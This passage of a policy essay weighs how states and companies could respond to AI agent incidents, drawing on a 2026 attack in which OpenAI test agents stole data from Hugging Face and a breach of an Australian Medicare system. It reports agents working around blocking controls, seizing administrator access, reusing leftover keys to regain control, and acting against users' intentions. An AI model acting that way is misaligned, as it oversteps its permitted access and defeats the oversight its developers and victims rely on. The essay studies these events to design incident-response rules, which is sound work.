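The researchers' first visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and increased the number of records of individual agents' work it gave them from about 285 to about 1,300. They still could not run the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports a further objection from Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, most of which fell outside the agreed dates, was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

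OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in, and their report contained many embarrassing details. But outsiders who need an invitation have to consider whether they will be invited again. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

METR had asked for much more in serious incidents generally. It wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations, with access to run the models and examine training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI alone decided how much of this to allow, although Hugging Face was the company its agents had stolen from.

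### Who is the affected party?

Several organisations could claim to be the affected party in the July attack. Hugging Face lost data and credentials. OpenAI lost control of its agents and then of some of its own systems. Modal, a cloud company, hosted a customer's application that the agents hijacked without compromising Modal's platform. Another firm, which OpenAI does not name, hosted the account where the agents stored stolen files. The government of the country where the servers are located might also claim a say if the public depends on the hacked company. The question was simpler in Australia because the hacked organisation was part of the government.

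Much of the conflict disappears if each party can ask for help only on its own systems, just as a state can admit foreign troops only to its own territory. Hugging Face could invite investigators to examine its servers and ask OpenAI for records, but it could not let anyone into OpenAI's offices. Modal could freeze the hijacked application under its contract with the customer, even if the customer wanted to keep it running.

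The developer and the victim may still disagree about whether to stop the agents. The victim should have the final say, because the developer would lose some test results in a pause, while the victim may be losing control of its business. That doesn't give the victim a right to inspect the developer's model. If a hacked company refuses help while its machines are being used against others, its government has a good reason to step in under domestic law, but it has much less reason to overrule the company if the damage stays inside it.

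They may also disagree about publicity. The security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. An agency still repairing a flaw has good reason to want this. But either side could then keep the public uninformed indefinitely, so any such promise should have an end date.

### Ignorance, concealment, speed and secrecy

A victim can ask for forensic help as soon as it sees an intrusion, but it must know whose agents are responsible before it can ask the developer to stop them. A central body could send the request to every major developer at once, much as the IAEA passes on requests for nuclear help. Each developer would compare the victim's technical evidence with its own logs. The central body should circulate only details such as server and account names, not stolen credentials, which Hugging Face took care to keep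 within its own systems.

This remedy fails if nobody has noticed the break-in, as happened in Australia. Only the developer could report it there, and developers have reasons to stay silent. A company that reports an incident may lose customers or face lawsuits, and Australia's taskforce is considering whether the breach was a crime.

The two cases provide little evidence of deliberate concealment. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link the day it found it, and the company in the Medicare case emailed the victim, which it would hardly have done if it were determined to hide the breach. But these are only the cases that came to light, and they may make developers look more forthcoming than they are. According to The Indian Express, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam said he could not be sure the July attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

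Speed is a separate problem. In July, the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers about eleven and a half hours after the first leak. ENISA has 48 hours to answer a request to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, so even a request sent at the first leak might not have been answered until after the last large theft. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. For accidental losses of control, he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic measures that people set up beforehand and can easily reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Against an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends a planned series of stronger measures that people authorise step by step.

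The July attack doesn't fit neatly into either category. The agents had no apparent aim beyond passing their test, but they worked around the controls that blocked them. A simple automatic stop might have worked only until they found another route.

Help can also expose secrets, because logs of an agent's activity may contain the victim's passwords and clues to how the developer trains its models. OpenAI dealt with this by making the researchers read the logs in its offices. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose owners also care about their intellectual property. An agreement could let a neutral person settle disputes over redactions, so that the company could not use trade secrets as an excuse to remove embarrassing facts.

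State secrets are harder to handle. If an agent broke into a defence ministry, the government would probably not admit foreign investigators under any terms. But it could still ask the developer for the agent's records, which would help it without letting outsiders into the ministry's network.

### Why keep the request rule?

If a foreign cyber agency had spotted the July attack and entered Hugging Face's servers to stop it, Hugging Face's staff would have seen a second unknown intruder and might well have taken it for part of the same attack. If the agency had instead attacked the apparent source, it could have hit the hijacked application on Modal, whose owner was another victim. Between rival states, a mistake like this could start a crisis, and a channel like the one the United States and China have agreed on might not resolve it in time.

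Governments may also refuse to join an agreement that permits uninvited entry, though the evidence for this is mixed. African states accepted a treaty that allows intervention without a request, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted inspections they cannot refuse. However, neither power has been used much, and governments can more easily accept a power they don't expect anyone to use. An AI agreement would need to work within hours and might involve the computers of a country's most valuable companies.

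These are good arguments for requiring consent before outsiders enter a network. They are much weaker as arguments against making a developer report an incident or stop its own agents, because neither duty gives outsiders access to the network.

### Four designs

The terms below are illustrative. They show how four possible agreements could limit outside action.

| Design | Permitted actions | Proportionality | Expiry | Review |
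|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh request alone | Help on the affected party's own systems | Limits set in the request | When the task ends, or after 30 days unless renewed | Helper and affected party exchange written accounts |
| Request plus notification duty | An authority receives warnings; helpers enter only on request | Brief first notice; more detail as the evidence improves | Updates end when the authority closes the case | An auditor checks when the developer knew and when it reported |
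| Advance consent with two hours to object | Pause a named test, freeze an account, preserve records | Mildest measure likely to stop the harm | 72 hours, unless the parties concerned agree to more | Independent review within 30 days; compensation for excessive measures |
| Collective authorisation | Member states order companies under their own laws to stop a system | Serious damage in at least two states; measures matched to it | Seven days, unless members vote again | Public report by people with no stake in the companies |

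Relying on a *fresh request alone* is close to what happened. Australia could not have asked OpenAI for anything before 10 September, and Hugging Face already had specialists working by 16 July. The helpers acted quickly once someone called them. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI the day after it learned of the breach. A request to all developers at once, with 24 hours to reply, could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI around 17 July, but only if the evidence was ready and OpenAI had searched its logs properly.

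A request trigger could be combined with a notification duty. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a case explaining why it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, so the duty would cover near misses. But the proposal concerns AI systems already available to the public. A duty that reliably covered the two incidents of 2026 would have to include developers' internal tests, since an unreleased model drove most of the July attack.

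With that change, Australia would have heard about the breach by 13 August, at least 28 days earlier than it did. For Hugging Face, the result depends on which event starts the reporting period. If only confirmed harm to outsiders counts, the duty would have changed nothing, because OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link the same day it found it. If an agent's unauthorised administrator access also counts, OpenAI would have had to report by 6 July, five days before the attack. The agency could then have questioned the decision to resume testing on 7 July, but it would not have known that Hugging Face was in danger, and a notification duty alone would not have let it stop the tests. Ortega also proposes that the agency coordinate emergency containment.

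Such a broad duty could bring the agency more reports than it can handle. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at leading companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Only a few concrete events should therefore trigger the duty, such as unauthorised administrator access or entry into somebody else's system. The agency also needs a contact point staffed at all hours, or a warning could sit unread, as OpenAI's email did.

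Developers, cloud companies and likely victims could consent in advance to emergency measures, with a short time to object to each one. If an incident centre had strong evidence that agents were out of control, it would tell the companies concerned which test to pause or which account to freeze. Silence for two hours would count as permission, as it does under the ship-boarding agreement between the United States and Liberia. The companies would carry out the measure themselves, so the centre would not enter their networks. A company could object to a measure on its own systems, but it could not stop others from protecting theirs. If OpenAI refused to pause a test, for example, Modal could still freeze the hijacked application.

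Two hours would have been short enough in July, since the agents needed more than eleven hours to get from the first leak to running commands. But someone would have had to notice the attack that Saturday morning and alert the centre. The discovery of 5 July offered a better chance, because the agreement could have required OpenAI to keep similar tests on hold until an outsider had checked its repairs. The outsider might have missed the remaining weakness too, and OpenAI evidently thought it had fixed the problem. In the Medicare case, there is no sign that the agent was still active when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the centre could only have preserved the records.

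The centre could judge proportionality using the calculation for the drifting tanker. Suppose continuing a test carries a 5 percent chance of causing $10 million in damage, and a pause would prevent half of that damage. On average, the pause would prevent $250,000 in damage, which would justify losing $50,000 of work but not shutting down a public service at a cost of $5 million.

The centre's authority should end after 72 hours, but the developer should still have to show that the danger is gone before it restarts the test. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original danger. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

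*Collective authorisation.* A vote would have helped little in either the Medicare breach or the July attack. The breach crossed a border but was too minor to justify emergency action by a group of states. During the attack, nobody knew enough to call a vote. Even a body that decided within about a day, as the CSTO did for Kazakhstan, would have needed someone to tell it what was happening and which company to stop.

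This design is more useful when damage is spreading through several countries and the developer's own government will not act. Gruetzemacher notes that to respond to an AI system established in many countries, states would have to either coordinate or violate other states' sovereignty, and a vote is one way to coordinate. Like Germany's rule for disasters, the design should depend on damage in two or more states, not merely on activity that crosses borders, because ordinary internet traffic does that constantly. Such damage is harder to locate than a flood, however. A few countries host most of the leading developers, and if they stay out or vote no, the other members can only restrict the system within their own borders.

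| Design | Likely effect in the Medicare case | Likely effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh request alone | None before 10 September, unless Australia had spotted the breach | Perhaps an earlier link to OpenAI, after the theft |
| Request plus notification duty | Warning by 13 August | Warning to an authority by 6 July, if the duty covers loss of control inside the company |
| Advance consent | Records preserved in August | Tests possibly still on hold when the attack would have begun |
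| Collective authorisation | None | None during the attack |

The notification duty is the most dependable improvement, because it requires only that OpenAI report what it already knew. Advance consent could have helped Hugging Face more, but only if an outsider had judged the repairs better than OpenAI did. The two can be combined so that developers report and pause tests without a request, while outsiders still need one to enter a network.

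Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. Developers would have to check regularly what their agents do on other people's systems to shorten that delay. If a weekly check had caught the breach and OpenAI had reported it within a day, Australia would have known by 27 June. Checking every run that closely could be expensive, but a developer could start with runs that have internet access.
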